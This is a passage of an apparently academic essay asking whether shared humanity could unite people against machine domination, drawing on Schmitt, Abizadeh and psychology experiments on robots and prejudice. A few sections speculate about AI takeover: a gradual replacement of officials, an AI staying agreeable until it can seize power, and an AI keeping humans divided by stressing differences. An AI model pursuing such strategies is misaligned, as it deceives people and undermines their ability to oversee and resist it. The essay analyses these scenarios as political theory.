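A more serious problem is that rescuers may have been modest when they said, as they often did, that they had only been human. A contributor to Partisan Review (1992) longed to believe that the rescuers were therefore ordinary human beings and the bystanders the exception, but she could not get past how exceptional the rescuers' conduct was. Many bystanders presumably also thought that Jews were human beings, so that belief can't by itself explain why some people helped and others didn't. *The Face of the Other* reports that three of the main studies, by Nechama Tec, the Oliners and Eva Fogelman, interpret the rescuers differently but all trace their behaviour to childhood. The article itself suggests that some people respond by instinct, perhaps for genetic reasons. If so, rescuers may have acted on impulse and explained it later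 as "common humanity".

Rorty's guess was partly about what rescuers would say if asked, and he seems to have been wrong about that, but he may have been right about where their solidarity came from. A child whose parents teach her to see strangers as fellow humans has acquired a solidarity that somebody made. People can also give up the idea of a human essence and still help others. *Rorty's nation*, which defends him against Geras, points out that a pragmatist who is an anti-realist about famines will also be an anti-realist about food, and can still send food to the hungry.

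The rescuers are encouraging evidence for premise 3. Some people have risked their lives for strangers and given shared humanity as the reason, with no aliens or machines to unite against. But they were a small minority in occupied Europe, even allowing for the many whom nobody recorded. A coalition against machine domination would need far more people, though most of them might not have to do as much.

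### Schmitt on humanity and its enemies

The German jurist Carl Schmitt doubted that humanity could ever be a political group. He joined the Nazi party in 1933, but scholars still argue with his ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* lists his conception of international order as one focus of recent interest.

In *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt argues that the distinction between friend and enemy marks out politics, as good and evil mark out morality and profitable and unprofitable mark out economics. An enemy in his sense is a public opponent so alien that a conflict with him could end in killing. The enemy need not be wicked or ugly, and it may even be profitable to do business with him. Schmitt thinks "Love your enemies" applies only to private adversaries, and observes that no Christian ever took it as a reason to surrender Europe to the Turks.

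If politics needs enemies, humanity as a whole can have no politics. Schmitt says humanity has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", because anyone a human fights is human too. If war became impossible everywhere, he says, people would still have law, art, trade and entertainment, but nobody could require them to give their lives.

States still fight in humanity's name. Schmitt thinks a state that does this claims a word that covers everyone for its own side alone. Adapting a saying of the French anarchist Proudhon, he writes that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He argues that this makes wars crueller, because it puts the opponent outside humanity and so denies them humane treatment. Schmitt recalls that the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf quoted with approval Francis Bacon's view that nature had outlawed certain peoples, such as American Indians who ate human flesh.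 Schmitt adds that, as civilisation advances, a people might be outlawed for failing to pay its debts.

The man who gave this warning joined the Nazis a year after the 1932 edition of the book, but the warning doesn't depend on his character. McLellan, who shares Geras's admiration for the rescuers' feeling of common humanity, also says in *Universals of man* that definitions reflecting dominant interests have been a burden on humanity as a whole.

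Schmitt's conclusion about humanity is partly a matter of definition. He allows that all humans could live together in peace but denies that the result would be politics. His more substantial claim is that nobody can demand sacrifices unless there is an enemy. Doctors risk their lives in epidemics without one, but Schmitt would call that a private decision, since he accepts that individuals may die for whatever they like. A human coalition might therefore manage with volunteers, but on his view it would struggle if it needed conscripts.

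### Whether a hostile AI would fill the gap

Schmitt's phrase "at least not on this planet" allows for Reagan's aliens and may also allow for AI. He says humanity has no enemy because any enemy would be human, but an AI would not be. Rae (2016) argues in *The real enmity of Carl Schmitt’s concept of the political* that Schmitt bases the choice of enemy on the perceived threat another poses. An AI that set out to destroy people's way of life, and was ready to kill them, would pose the kind of threat that makes an enemy in Schmitt's sense.

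But Schmitt also says that an enemy exists only when one "fighting collectivity of people" confronts another. He mainly wants to exclude private quarrels, so he could perhaps drop the word "people" from this definition, but dropping "collectivity" would be harder. A flood kills people without being their enemy, and thousands of AI systems that did harm separately, with no common purpose, might be more like a flood than an army. Hanson's doubt that AIs would form a single side therefore matters here too.

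Humanity also has nobody to decide that AI is the enemy. Schmitt thinks that a people exists politically only while it decides for itself who its enemy is, and that no neutral judge can decide for it. At present, each government would decide separately. The United States might declare Chinese AI systems the enemies of mankind while keeping its own, which Schmitt would see as one state using the name of humanity against a rival. An AI would probably also have human engineers, guards and customers on its side. A coalition that fought them in the name of humanity might come to treat them as less than human.

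A quiet takeover might never produce an enemy. In Schmitt's view, economics involves only competitors. An AI that gradually replaced clerks, then managers, then ministers, because it did their jobs better, might never bring anyone close to combat. Schmitt allows that any conflict becomes political once it is intense enough, but by then the ministers might have little power left to resist.

Schmitt's remarks on protection suggest another way people could lose the power to decide. He holds that whoever protects people can claim their obedience, and that if a people is too afraid to defend itself, another will do so and then choose that people's enemies. If people came to rely on one AI system to defend them against all the others, on Schmitt's account it would become their ruler, even if it had never threatened them. This is close to what Sparrow fears from a friendly superintelligence.

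A unified AI that openly attacked everyone could therefore be humanity's enemy in roughly Schmitt's sense. His concept applies less well to an AI that is less like an invading army.

### Abizadeh's argument that no outsider is necessary

Schmitt's followers often treat the need for an outsider as part of the very idea of a group. If they are right, an identity shared by all humans makes no sense until something non-human turns up. Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, goes through the main arguments for this view and rejects each of them. One argument, which derives from Hegel, runs roughly as follows:

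1. A person can see herself as a self only if someone else, whom she also sees as a self, recognises her.
2. What an individual needs in order to have an identity, a group needs too.
3. So a group can have an identity only if an outside group recognises it.

Abizadeh objects to the second step, which he calls a compositional fallacy because it assumes that a whole must have the same needs as its parts. An orchestra doesn't need a chair just because each of its violinists does. As Morozov (2019) explains in *Community Beyond Hegemony?*, Abizadeh's alternative is that a group can get all the recognition it needs from its own members. The people of a remote village, for example, can regard one another as fellow villagers even if no outsider does.

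The philosopher Charles Taylor holds that people develop a sense of who they are only by talking with others. Some have inferred that a group likewise needs outsiders to talk to. Abizadeh replies that the group's members can talk to each other, as humans already do a great deal.

Another argument comes from Jacques Derrida's idea that a thing has an identity only by differing from something else. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe concludes that every "us" requires a "them". Abizadeh accepts that identity requires difference, but denies that the difference has to be from an outsider. He distinguishes four kinds of "other", which can be applied to humanity like this:

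- An other in the strict sense has no members in common with humanity, as whales don't.
- An overlapping other has some. Beings who can hold a conversation are an example, if chatbots count and newborns don't.
- An encompassed other falls wholly within humanity, as Brazilians do.
- An encompassing other includes all of humanity and more, as mammals do.

Humanity differs from a part of it such as Brazil, even though every Brazilian is human. People can therefore understand what "humanity" means by comparing it with its parts, without excluding anyone from it.

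Abizadeh then asks why, even if a group did need an other, that other would have to be an enemy. A stranger might be a "willing and cooperative aid to my survival". War is always possible, but Schmitt treats that possibility as though it had to shape every political relationship.

Abizadeh also thinks Schmitt conflates two kinds of sovereignty. Internal sovereignty is final authority over the people inside a political community, and external sovereignty is independence from those outside it. Their combination is a product of history, though they look inseparable because modern states usually claim both and nationalists tie national identity to them. A world government could have final authority over everyone with no foreigners to be independent of.

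He concludes that a shared global identity "may face many obstacles", but that conceptual confusion is not one of them.

Morozov thinks Abizadeh's argument works against Taylor but not against Mouffe and her collaborator Ernesto Laclau. Abizadeh assumes that groups consist of individuals, so exclusion means denying someone membership. For Mouffe and Laclau, a political community excludes positions, and any individual can end up in an excluded position. Morozov's example is Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead in 2005 because they mistook him for a terrorist. A community that included every human might therefore still need to exclude something, such as the view that machines should rule.

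Morozov also discusses Not in Our Name, a movement against George W. Bush's "war on terror". Its "our" could include anyone in the world, but the movement began by opposing a government. He suspects that even a community open to everyone would need opponents to form, because some people would resist it.

This is plausible as a description of political movements, but it does little to weaken Abizadeh's argument. A coalition against machine domination opposes something, but its members might still think of themselves as fellow humans if their opponents gave up. Opposing a position also leaves individuals free to change sides, and Morozov himself notes that a community can win over an opponent and make her a member.

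### What logic leaves open

Abizadeh shows that people *could* have a common identity without an outsider. They might still feel little loyalty to it until they face one, but that is a question for psychology.

An outsider can make people aware of an identity they rarely think about, even without attacking anyone. A Dane may hardly think of herself as European until she spends a year in Texas. Talking to a machine on the telephone might similarly remind a caller that she is human, whether or not the machine is helpful.

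Getting people to make sacrifices for that identity is harder, and experiments on common threats are relevant to whether doing so requires an enemy. The rescuers' example suggests that at least some people don't need an enemy outside humanity. But the rescuers did have human enemies, and the people they saved were often standing at their door.

Humanity's own past might serve in place of an outsider. Some scholars say that the European Union defines itself against Europe's history of war. Morozov replies that a past which still matters politically usually has living defenders, who then become the outsiders. He may be right about Europe, where people still argue over who was to blame for what. A human coalition that defined itself against slavery, for example, would face fewer defenders of that past, but it would have to persuade people that rule by machines is a similar evil.

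### When the outsider is friendly

Even if a shared human identity doesn't logically require an outsider, people might unite as humans only while they see AI as one. Their unity would then last only as long as that perception. Schmitt says political terms turn into "empty and ghostlike abstractions" once the conflict behind them disappears. His example is that Germans who called for a league of peoples in the eighteenth century meant something definite, because they were opposing a league of monarchs. The phrase lost its force as monarchy lost its political importance.

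People could stop seeing AI as an outsider if it were pleasant and useful. That would be harmless if AI had no power over them, but a pleasant machine can dominate people, in Pettit's sense, as much as an unpleasant one. A coalition based on fear of a hostile AI would be most effective against an open attack, which people would probably resist anyway, and least effective against the benevolent master Sparrow describes. An AI that intended to seize power would also have good reason to be agreeable until it could do so.

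AI's usefulness would also divide the coalition, because AI helps some members more than others. A woman whose cancer an AI caught early will see it differently from a radiologist who lost his job to it. Schmitt thought people could trade with an enemy and still regard him as an enemy, but that is harder when the trade saves their lives.

The coalition's leaders might be tempted to keep people afraid of AI, for example by playing down evidence that a system was safe. If members found out, they would have good reason to distrust the next warning, even if it were true.

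People who object to unchecked power don't have this problem, since they can keep objecting however well the machine behaves. Neither do people like the rescuers, if Geras is right about their motives. They might still help a stranger even after they had come to enjoy the machines' company, though Rorty would not expect many people to be like them.

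## Experiments on whether robots and AI bring people together

Abizadeh showed that a group can in principle have an identity without an outsider. The American sociologist William Graham Sumner believed that in practice comradeship inside a group and war against outsiders strengthen each other. His book *Folkways* (1906) made familiar the word "ethnocentrism", which means putting one's own group at the centre of everything and rating all others by its standards. If Sumner was right that hostility to outsiders strengthens comradeship, AI could unite humans by giving them a shared outsider to be hostile to. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, first on schoolboys and summer campers and more recently on adults thinking about robots.

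### Favouritism without hostility

In 1971 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues reported that a trivial distinction can be enough to make people favour their own group. They showed paintings by Klee and Kandinsky to teenage boys in Bristol, then assigned each boy at random to a group that supposedly preferred one of the painters. No boy knew who else was in his group, and none could give money to himself. Even so, when the boys divided money between two others, they favoured members of their own group. In one set of choices, a boy could give 19 points to a fellow member and 25 to an outsider, or 7 and 1, or something in between. The first option earned his group the most, but the boys leaned towards options that put their group ahead of the other, even though their group then earned less.

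Psychologists call these minimal groups. Experiments with them suggest that merely sorting the world into humans and machines could produce some loyalty among humans, but sorting people into users of rival chatbots might do the same.

The American psychologist Marilynn Brewer distinguished this favouritism from hatred. She and Donald Campbell surveyed 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, which generally rated themselves above other groups on qualities such as trustworthiness. But how highly a group rated itself was almost unrelated to how much distance it wanted to keep from others. Brewer argued in 1999 that people depend on their own group for trust and help, and that hostility to outsiders needs a further cause, such as a threat or a struggle over resources. So a coalition of humans could form without hating machines. Favouritism can still be unfair, however, since a manager who does favours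 only for his own group can shut everyone else out without disliking them.

### Robbers Cave and its critics

Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-American psychologist, ran the best-known experiment on how hostile groups make peace. In 1954 he brought 22 boys of about eleven, all from similar families, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They lived in two separate groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and then competed in a tournament for prizes. They burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not reduce the hostility. Sherif's staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a truck that wouldn't start, which both groups pulled with a rope. Before this, fewer than a tenth of the friends the boys named were in the other group. Afterwards, the share was about a third for the Rattlers and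 a quarter for the Eagles.

Sherif had also tried something closer to Reagan's alien threat at a camp in 1949, where he had his two groups join forces against a softball team from outside. The groups' hostility toward each other eased for a while, but Sherif didn't think much of the method because it replaced a small conflict with a larger one.

Critics doubt that Robbers Cave shows how groups behave when left alone. The psychologist Michael Billig pointed out in the 1970s that the camp contained a third group, the experimenters, who had power over the other two. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the writer Gina Perry used Sherif's archives to argue that his staff had encouraged the hostility. She also described a 1953 camp that Sherif abandoned, where the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff tampered with their belongings so that each group would blame the other,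 the boys suspected the adults instead.

Sherif's abandoned 1953 camp may be the more useful one for thinking about machine domination. An AI system or company trying to keep people divided would be in the position of Sherif's staff, and the boys resisted the staff because they already knew and trusted one another. Still, results from a few dozen American children are weak evidence of how nations behave.

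### From two groups to one

The American psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio based their common in-group identity model on this kind of peacemaking. According to the model, when people start to see "us" and "them" as a larger "we", they extend the favouritism they show insiders to former outsiders. They don't have to become impartial, since a Rattler who comes to see an Eagle as a fellow camper still favours campers.

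Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, describe several difficulties with uniting people under a larger category. Members of a dominant group often treat their own habits as the standard for the whole category, so white Americans may see immigrants as not properly American. A movement for humanity based in California could similarly treat its own habits as the standard for all humans. People may also refuse to give up an identity they value. The usual remedy is a dual identity, such as being both Latin American and American.

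Another difficulty is that feeling like one group can weaken people's will to fight injustice within it, an effect psychologists call the "irony of harmony". Earlier research found that reminders of common humanity made victims of historical atrocities more forgiving but less willing to take collective action. *The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action* (2026) reports that this doesn't hold for all victim groups. Where it does, an appeal to humanity might discourage the people with the most reason to organise, such as the warehouse workers whose hours the firm's software cuts.

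### Six studies of robots and prejudice

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, applied the model to machines. They reasoned that robots might make the differences between humans look small, since Christians and Muslims disagree about God but are both made of flesh and blood. They call this sense of closeness to all humans *panhumanism*. They ran six studies, mostly with online workers, and reported 3,312 participants in total, though the six final samples add up to 3,022.

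The first study only looked for a correlation. Among 181 people, those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations (*r* = −0.18). They were also less likely to refuse such people as neighbours (−0.16) and to agree with hostile statements about immigrants (−0.25). The relationship mostly held when the researchers controlled for age, gender and conservatism. But for those calculations they first subtracted each person's average from his answers, which tends to produce negative correlations by itself, because anyone whose score for robots is above his average must have other scores below it.

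The next three studies were experiments. In one, 323 people read a news article that said either that robots were taking over human jobs or that robots were a fad. Readers of the first article rejected an average of 0.38 of the four groups as neighbours, compared with 0.59 for readers of the second. The differences on all three measures of prejudice were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and one was not statistically significant. As the researchers admit, there was no neutral article for comparison, so the second article may have made its readers more prejudiced.

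In the third study, 599 people rated how they would feel about someone from each of the four groups marrying their child, running their company, or serving as their doctor, politician or military commander. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the human outsiders almost 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. This may show a wider sense of "us", but the outsiders may also have just seemed more acceptable when compared with a robot, which could raise their ratings without creating any solidarity.

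In the fourth study, 729 people played the treasurer of an imaginary community and gave out bonuses averaging 100 dollars. When all the workers were human, white workers received 4.67 dollars more than Black workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was 1.29 dollars. The gap between white and Asian workers also narrowed, from 2.58 to 1.18 dollars, but this change could easily have been chance. The bonuses are better evidence than the ratings because participants had to divide up a sum rather than just express an attitude, though the money was imaginary and generosity cost them nothing.

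The last two studies tested whether panhumanism explained the effect. In the fifth, 583 people wrote a few sentences about either the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted twelve groups, including Muslims, Christians, immigrants and political extremists, into the same box as themselves or a separate one. Those who had written about robots put one more group in their own box, on average. People who included more groups were less prejudiced, but those who had written about robots were no less prejudiced overall than the others. The researchers suggest that the sorting task may have distracted participants, or that the result was chance.

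The sixth study, with 607 people, used a simpler measure. Participants saw six pairs of circles labelled "You" and "Humanity", ranging from completely separate to completely overlapping, and chose the pair that best described them. Those who had first read that robots might soon marry people, take their jobs and run for office chose pairs about two thirds of a step closer to complete overlap. They also rated human outsiders about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. White, Black and Hispanic participants responded similarly.

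Jackson and colleagues say that panhumanism fully explains this last result, but their figures suggest it explains only part of it. Each step of overlap was associated with about 3.2 extra points for outsiders, so two thirds of a step accounts for only about 2 of the 5 points. The text given to participants also asked them to consider how they might feel about other humans as robots spread, which some may have taken as a hint about how to answer.

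Across all six studies, the average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if thinking about robots made no difference. A shift of that size could matter across a large population, but the researchers measured it within minutes and didn't test whether it lasted.

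In their own data from 37 countries over 42 years, however, prejudice rose more in the countries that automated fastest, and rising unemployment explained part of this. The researchers offer two ways to reconcile these results. People may unite when they see robots as a distinct kind of being, such as humanoids in a factory, but compete when they see only an economic change, such as self-checkout tills. People may also need to know that machines are taking the jobs, because otherwise they may blame foreigners.

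### Blaming immigrants for automation

Other research has not supported the second suggestion. Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, gave people evidence that automation was a far bigger threat to jobs than immigration or trade. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), this didn't change their views on immigration or trade in any of her three studies. Workers who have blamed immigrants for years may start to blame robots too, without blaming immigrants any less.

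*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, covers 12 studies and 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. The more people thought automation harmed workers, the more negative their attitudes to immigrants were, even after the researchers accounted for political ideology and for worries about inflation, unions and jobs moving overseas. Fear of economic competition and fear for their own group's values and status each explained part of the link.

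Surveys like these can't show that one fear causes the other, since a gloomy person may dislike both robots and newcomers. *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the last of the 12 studies, which was an experiment. Participants imagined a company that had to lay off workers, and chose what percentage of each group to lay off. They chose a larger share of immigrants when the company was replacing people with technology than when it was restructuring, even though technology was clearly the cause of the layoffs.

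Automation also seems to affect how people vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to automation from the work that person would probably have done before robots arrived, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the country was adopting robots. They didn't rely on current jobs because someone whom a robot has already replaced may now be driving a taxi. According to Bocconi University, where the three work, a voter at the 75th percentile of exposure would be 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than one at the 25th. That is a large difference, because only about 5 per cent of the sample voted that way.

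This result held after the researchers accounted for nativism and cultural traditionalism, so some of these voters may have been protesting about their own prospects. It doesn't show that automation made voters more prejudiced. Stanig told PsyPost he suspects the protest went to the right partly because trade unions had declined. A strong union would have given a machinist from Turin and his Moroccan colleague a common organisation and a common complaint against their employer.

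Jackson and colleagues mention an observation that people tend to fear either immigrants or robots but seldom both. For example, Donald Trump often warned about immigration and Barack Obama about automation. But the survey experiment *Let Man Have Dominion* found that when automation threatened people's status, they wanted more restrictions on both immigration and technology. This complicates the case for a human coalition, because the people most eager to restrict machines may also want to keep other humans out.

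Threats from robots may also make people more willing to accept a ruler. PsyPost reports three experiments in which people who felt threatened by robots came to prefer more hierarchical and unequal societies. Yu, a researcher on the project, said the effect was weaker when people thought society could manage robots effectively. The psychological explanation is that a strict hierarchy makes other people predictable, which is comforting in uncertain times. A frightened public might then submit to a human strongman for protection against domination by machines.

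### Robots on the team

Marlena Fraune, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, has made people choose between a robot on their own side and a human on the other, which the studies by Jackson and colleagues did not do. In *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020), 81 students competed at guessing the prices of objects, in teams of two humans and two robots. After each round, one member of the winning team assigned each of the eight players a blast of noise at a different volume, so the student had to decide who would get the loudest. Fraune told the students that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for the humans, and they seem to have believed her.

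The students gave the softest blasts to their human teammates, but they also gave softer blasts to the robots on their own team than to the humans on the other team. They did this whether the robots were small talking humanoids or beeping discs built like robot vacuum cleaners. Fraune had found the same preference in earlier experiments, including ones where she varied the number of robots on a team.

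The students' ratings of the players were less striking. They liked their own robots and the rival humans equally (both 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7), though they felt more like part of a group with the robots (4.5) than with the rivals (3.7). Fraune concludes, as Brewer would expect, that people favour their side because they feel close to it and not because they dislike the other side. This makes the result harder to dismiss, because a soldier could protect the AI system that guards his unit at the expense of foreigners without hating them.

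The robots in this experiment had no goals of their own and were part of a team that humans had set up. The students might have behaved differently if the robots had been trying to take over the game. But particular companies and armies already use AI systems, so most people will encounter them as part of one human group or another. Premise 3 says that shared humanity can move people to side with one another, but among Fraune's students, team membership marked by a coloured armband outweighed it.

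### Machines that look human

People may treat humans and machines differently even when no teams are involved. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens even when the two are impossible to tell apart. In the first of six experiments, some participants saw a photograph of a person, and others saw the same photograph but read that it showed an advanced robot. Participants rated their comfort with the human at 7.0 out of 10 and with the supposed robot at 5.7. Obviously robotic faces scored 4.3.

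In another experiment, participants rated a woman in a pharmacy 8.6 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, but only 1.7 when they believed she was a robot. A further experiment suggested that biology explained the difference, since people who thought an employee was not a living organism also denied that she had empathy or could experience meaning. The participants had read that such robots would be able to do everything human employees could.

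One of the experiments resembles Savulescu's story about neighbours who turn out to be made of silicon. Participants rated an employee they believed to be human, then rated her again after learning that she was a robot. Her second rating was 5.5 out of 10, about the same as for an employee whom others had known to be a robot all along (5.7) and below the 6.4 for a human. Savulescu expected that most of us wouldn't be very bothered by such a discovery. But the participants had only seen a picture of a shop assistant, so the experiment is a poor test of how a man would react to learning this about his wife of thirty years.

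De Freitas and colleagues call this tendency "anti-robot speciesism". The name is fair only if the participants were wrong to doubt the robots' minds, and a person might reasonably doubt that a robot has a soul, whatever it looks like. The last experiment gives better evidence of bias, because people seem to have thought less of the robots' minds when it was convenient to do so. The researchers described robots that were mentally and physically indistinguishable from humans, and told some participants that the robots worked and died in radioactive mines. Those participants were less inclined to think that the robots understood harm, and their moral concern for the robots was 35 out of 100, compared with 51 among participants who weren't told about the mines.

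These results suggest that people may not accept friendly and capable machines as readily as Rorty's willingness to include robots implies. But their attitudes can change. In one experiment, some participants watched a professor argue that robots could have conscious minds, and others watched one argue the opposite. The first group rated their comfort with a robot shop assistant at 5.1 out of 10, compared with 3.9 in the second group, and their interest in a robot companion at 3.5, compared with 1.9. AI systems could make the same argument on their own behalf. The experiments also measured only how people feel about robots, so they don't show whether people who avoid a robot pharmacist become more loyal to human strangers.

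### From robots to AI

Most of these studies asked people to imagine robots, but *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (Wang and Peng, 2023) asked about the AI that people already used. Wang and Peng surveyed several large Chinese samples, mainly in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. People with more hands-on experience of how AI works identified more strongly with humanity (*r* = 0.30 in the first sample). People who made more use of AI products that required little understanding didn't identify more strongly, and in one sample they identified slightly less. Wang and Peng think AI leads people to identify with humanity only when they understand it well enough to see it as a rival kind of intelligence.

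In the main samples, the researchers subtracted people's identification with China from their identification with humanity. A programmer could therefore score highly just because he cared less about his country. A smaller study without this subtraction also found the link, which was stronger among 87 Americans (*r* = 0.71) than among 90 Chinese (0.36). But all the evidence is correlational, and people who already feel like citizens of the world may be more curious about technology.

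Wang and Peng also report an unpublished comparison directly relevant to Reagan's prediction, involving COVID-19, a non-human threat to every country. Among Chinese respondents, average national identity scores were higher in June 2020 (41.4) than in January (37.9), before the outbreak there. Identification with humanity did not change significantly. The two surveys involved only 319 people, and a virus can't talk or form a rival society as an AI might. But governments closed borders and competed for vaccines, so people had good reason to see the nation as the group that would protect them.

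Present-day AI can also affect human groups by talking to their members. Jeboda and colleagues had 658 white Americans hold a five-round conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The chatbot argued to some that Latin American immigrants and other residents were all Americans together, to others that immigrants could be both Latin American and American, and to others that the groups were culturally distinct. A control group talked about technology. The first two arguments made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, and people who heard them were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. But the conversations had no significant direct effect on whether people signed up for emails from organisations that help immigrants, which was the study's measure of behaviour.

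Other studies of conversations with AI have also found small improvements. *Deep canvassing using AI* tested long, personal conversations about immigration on 1,111 American adults, and prejudice fell by 0.13 standard deviations immediately afterwards. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that AI can reduce hostility between supporters of rival parties. In *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, a representative sample of 1,054 Americans preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts.

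In these experiments, AI brought people together as a trusted mediator, whereas Jackson and colleagues expected it to do so as an outsider. These roles conflict because people who rely on AI systems to explain their opponents may get on better with each other but find it harder to unite against those systems. The same tools can also divide people, which is why Jeboda and colleagues included a chatbot that stressed cultural differences. An AI system trying to keep humans apart could stress such differences, without tampering with anyone's belongings the way Sherif's staff did.

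### When people unite and when they find scapegoats

The bonus experiment and the layoffs experiment both asked people to divide something among workers while machines were entering the workplace. Discrimination fell in the bonus experiment, where robots were fellow members of the community, everyone's basic needs were covered, and participants gave out extra money. It rose in the layoffs experiment, where machines were the reason people would lose their jobs and participants had to choose who would go. The experiments differ in other ways too, so we can't be sure which difference mattered. But together with the international data on unemployment, they suggest that machines make people kinder to human outsiders mainly when humans aren't competing for the jobs that remain.

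Threat alone doesn't determine whether people come together. Robots reduced prejudice in the bonus experiment without threatening anyone, and Chinese respondents did not identify more strongly with humanity during the pandemic, even though it threatened everyone. It probably matters more whether people can do something about the threat together. The Rattlers and Eagles could pull a rope together, but an accountant who loses her job to software has no comparable shared task unless someone organises one, and blaming immigrants at the next election takes much less effort than organising.

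It also matters whether machines stand apart from every human group. An AI system that attacked all countries at once would resemble the robots that Jackson and colleagues asked people to imagine, and might well draw people together. But if American and Chinese AI systems work for their own governments, people are in the position of Fraune's students, who favored their own team's robots over the humans on the other team.

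If machines came to dominate gradually, the process would probably begin under the conditions that produce scapegoats. People would lose work and status at different times, each country would have its own AI systems, and few voters would see a common opponent. Unions, friendships across groups and a government that seemed able to manage the change could all make scapegoating less likely. All of these are easier to build before the losses begin. The boys at the abandoned camp, for example, had made friends before anyone tried to divide them.

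## Dehumanisation and who counts as human

People who fight in humanity's name have often treated their human enemies as outside humanity, as Schmitt warned. A coalition against machines may do the same, even though its main enemy isn't human. Some people will build the machines, defend them or fall in love with them, and members of the coalition may decide that these people aren't fully human either. Premise 4, the claim that appealing to shared humanity does no wrong grave enough to rule it out, depends partly on how likely they are to decide this.

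### Animals and machines

The Australian psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two ways of seeing people as less than human. Harriet Over, in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, describes the survey behind the distinction. Haslam and his colleagues asked participants which attributes humans have and other species lack. The answers were civility, refinement, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity. Participants also rated emotional responsiveness, warmth, openness, agency and emotional depth as characteristic of humans.

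Haslam concluded that people can liken others to animals by denying them qualities such as civility and reason (*animalistic dehumanisation*), as when a colonist calls the local people savages. They can also liken others to machines by denying them qualities such as warmth and agency (*mechanistic dehumanisation*), as when a manager treats warehouse staff as interchangeable parts. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) describes the mechanistic stereotype as "obedient, cold, and without agency".

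Calling a tax inspector a robot now means only that she is cold, but in a struggle against machines it would also suggest that she sided with them. Propagandists have usually compared their victims to animals that people already loathed, such as rats and lice. If people came to fear machines more than vermin, "machine" would be the obvious insult.

AI also affects which qualities people use to define humanity. Reason separates humans from cows but not from chatbots, which can reason and are usually polite. People who want to set humans apart from AI would therefore tend to point to warmth and emotional depth, which some humans seem to others to lack. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reports that people who make humanlike AI often associated robots with behaviour that autistic people prefer, such as communicating by text. A test meant to exclude chatbots could therefore also exclude an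 autistic man who prefers email to talking.

### Whether cruel people see their victims as human

The American philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks dehumanisation helps to explain genocide and slavery. On his account, people tend to believe that every kind of creature has a hidden essence that makes it what it is, whatever it looks like. To dehumanise someone is to think they have a subhuman essence. Smith argues that people are normally inhibited from killing other humans, but less so if they think of their victims as vermin.

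The philosopher Kate Manne objects that cruelty often depends on recognising that the victim is human. Only a human can be a rival or a traitor, or refuse a man the respect he thinks she owes him, and he may hate her for that. Manne adds that nobody keeps telling a rat that it is a rat, and the word insults a person because she isn't one.

Over supports this objection with examples from Nazi propaganda. In 1939 Hermann Esser described Jews as weeds, parasites and worms, but also as swindlers, thieves and beggars, which are terms for humans. Comparisons with animals also aren't always hostile. Hutu propagandists called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries chose a rattlesnake to represent themselves on a flag. Over thinks people usually attribute nasty but distinctly human qualities to outsiders, such as spite and cunning, and that this may endanger them more than being seen as animals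 would.

In later work, Smith argues that people who dehumanise others see them as human in appearance but subhuman in essence, and that this contradiction makes the victims seem uncanny. That would explain why Esser could write about worms and swindlers in the same tract. But it also makes Smith's account harder to test, since propaganda that treats the victims as human no longer counts against it.

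Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accuse Over of attacking a straw man and ignoring much of the research. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, agree that she mostly attacks an exaggerated version of the theory, but think her positive suggestions raise questions the field needed. Haslam's theory certainly doesn't require anyone to believe that a victim is literally a machine. In her response to these critics, Over says she is claiming that dehumanisation may explain less than it first appears to.

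Some experiments support her view of the milder forms. Earlier research had found that people who attributed fewer human traits to criminals wanted harsher punishments for them. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* describes six studies that reproduced this result, then tested whether it depended on how desirable the traits were. Thinking badly of the criminals predicted wanting harsh punishment, whereas denying them human traits did not. People may want to punish a cold man because they dislike coldness, without thinking of him as a machine.

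Different measures of dehumanisation also give different results. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* cites research in which people blatantly dehumanised many groups of outsiders, even minimal groups like Tajfel's, but did not attribute fewer human traits or complex emotions to them.

Dehumanisation may also follow violence instead of causing it. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* cites the sociologist Aliza Luft, who argues from cases including Rwanda and the Holocaust that dehumanising language may justify killing already under way. It may also relieve the killers' guilt.

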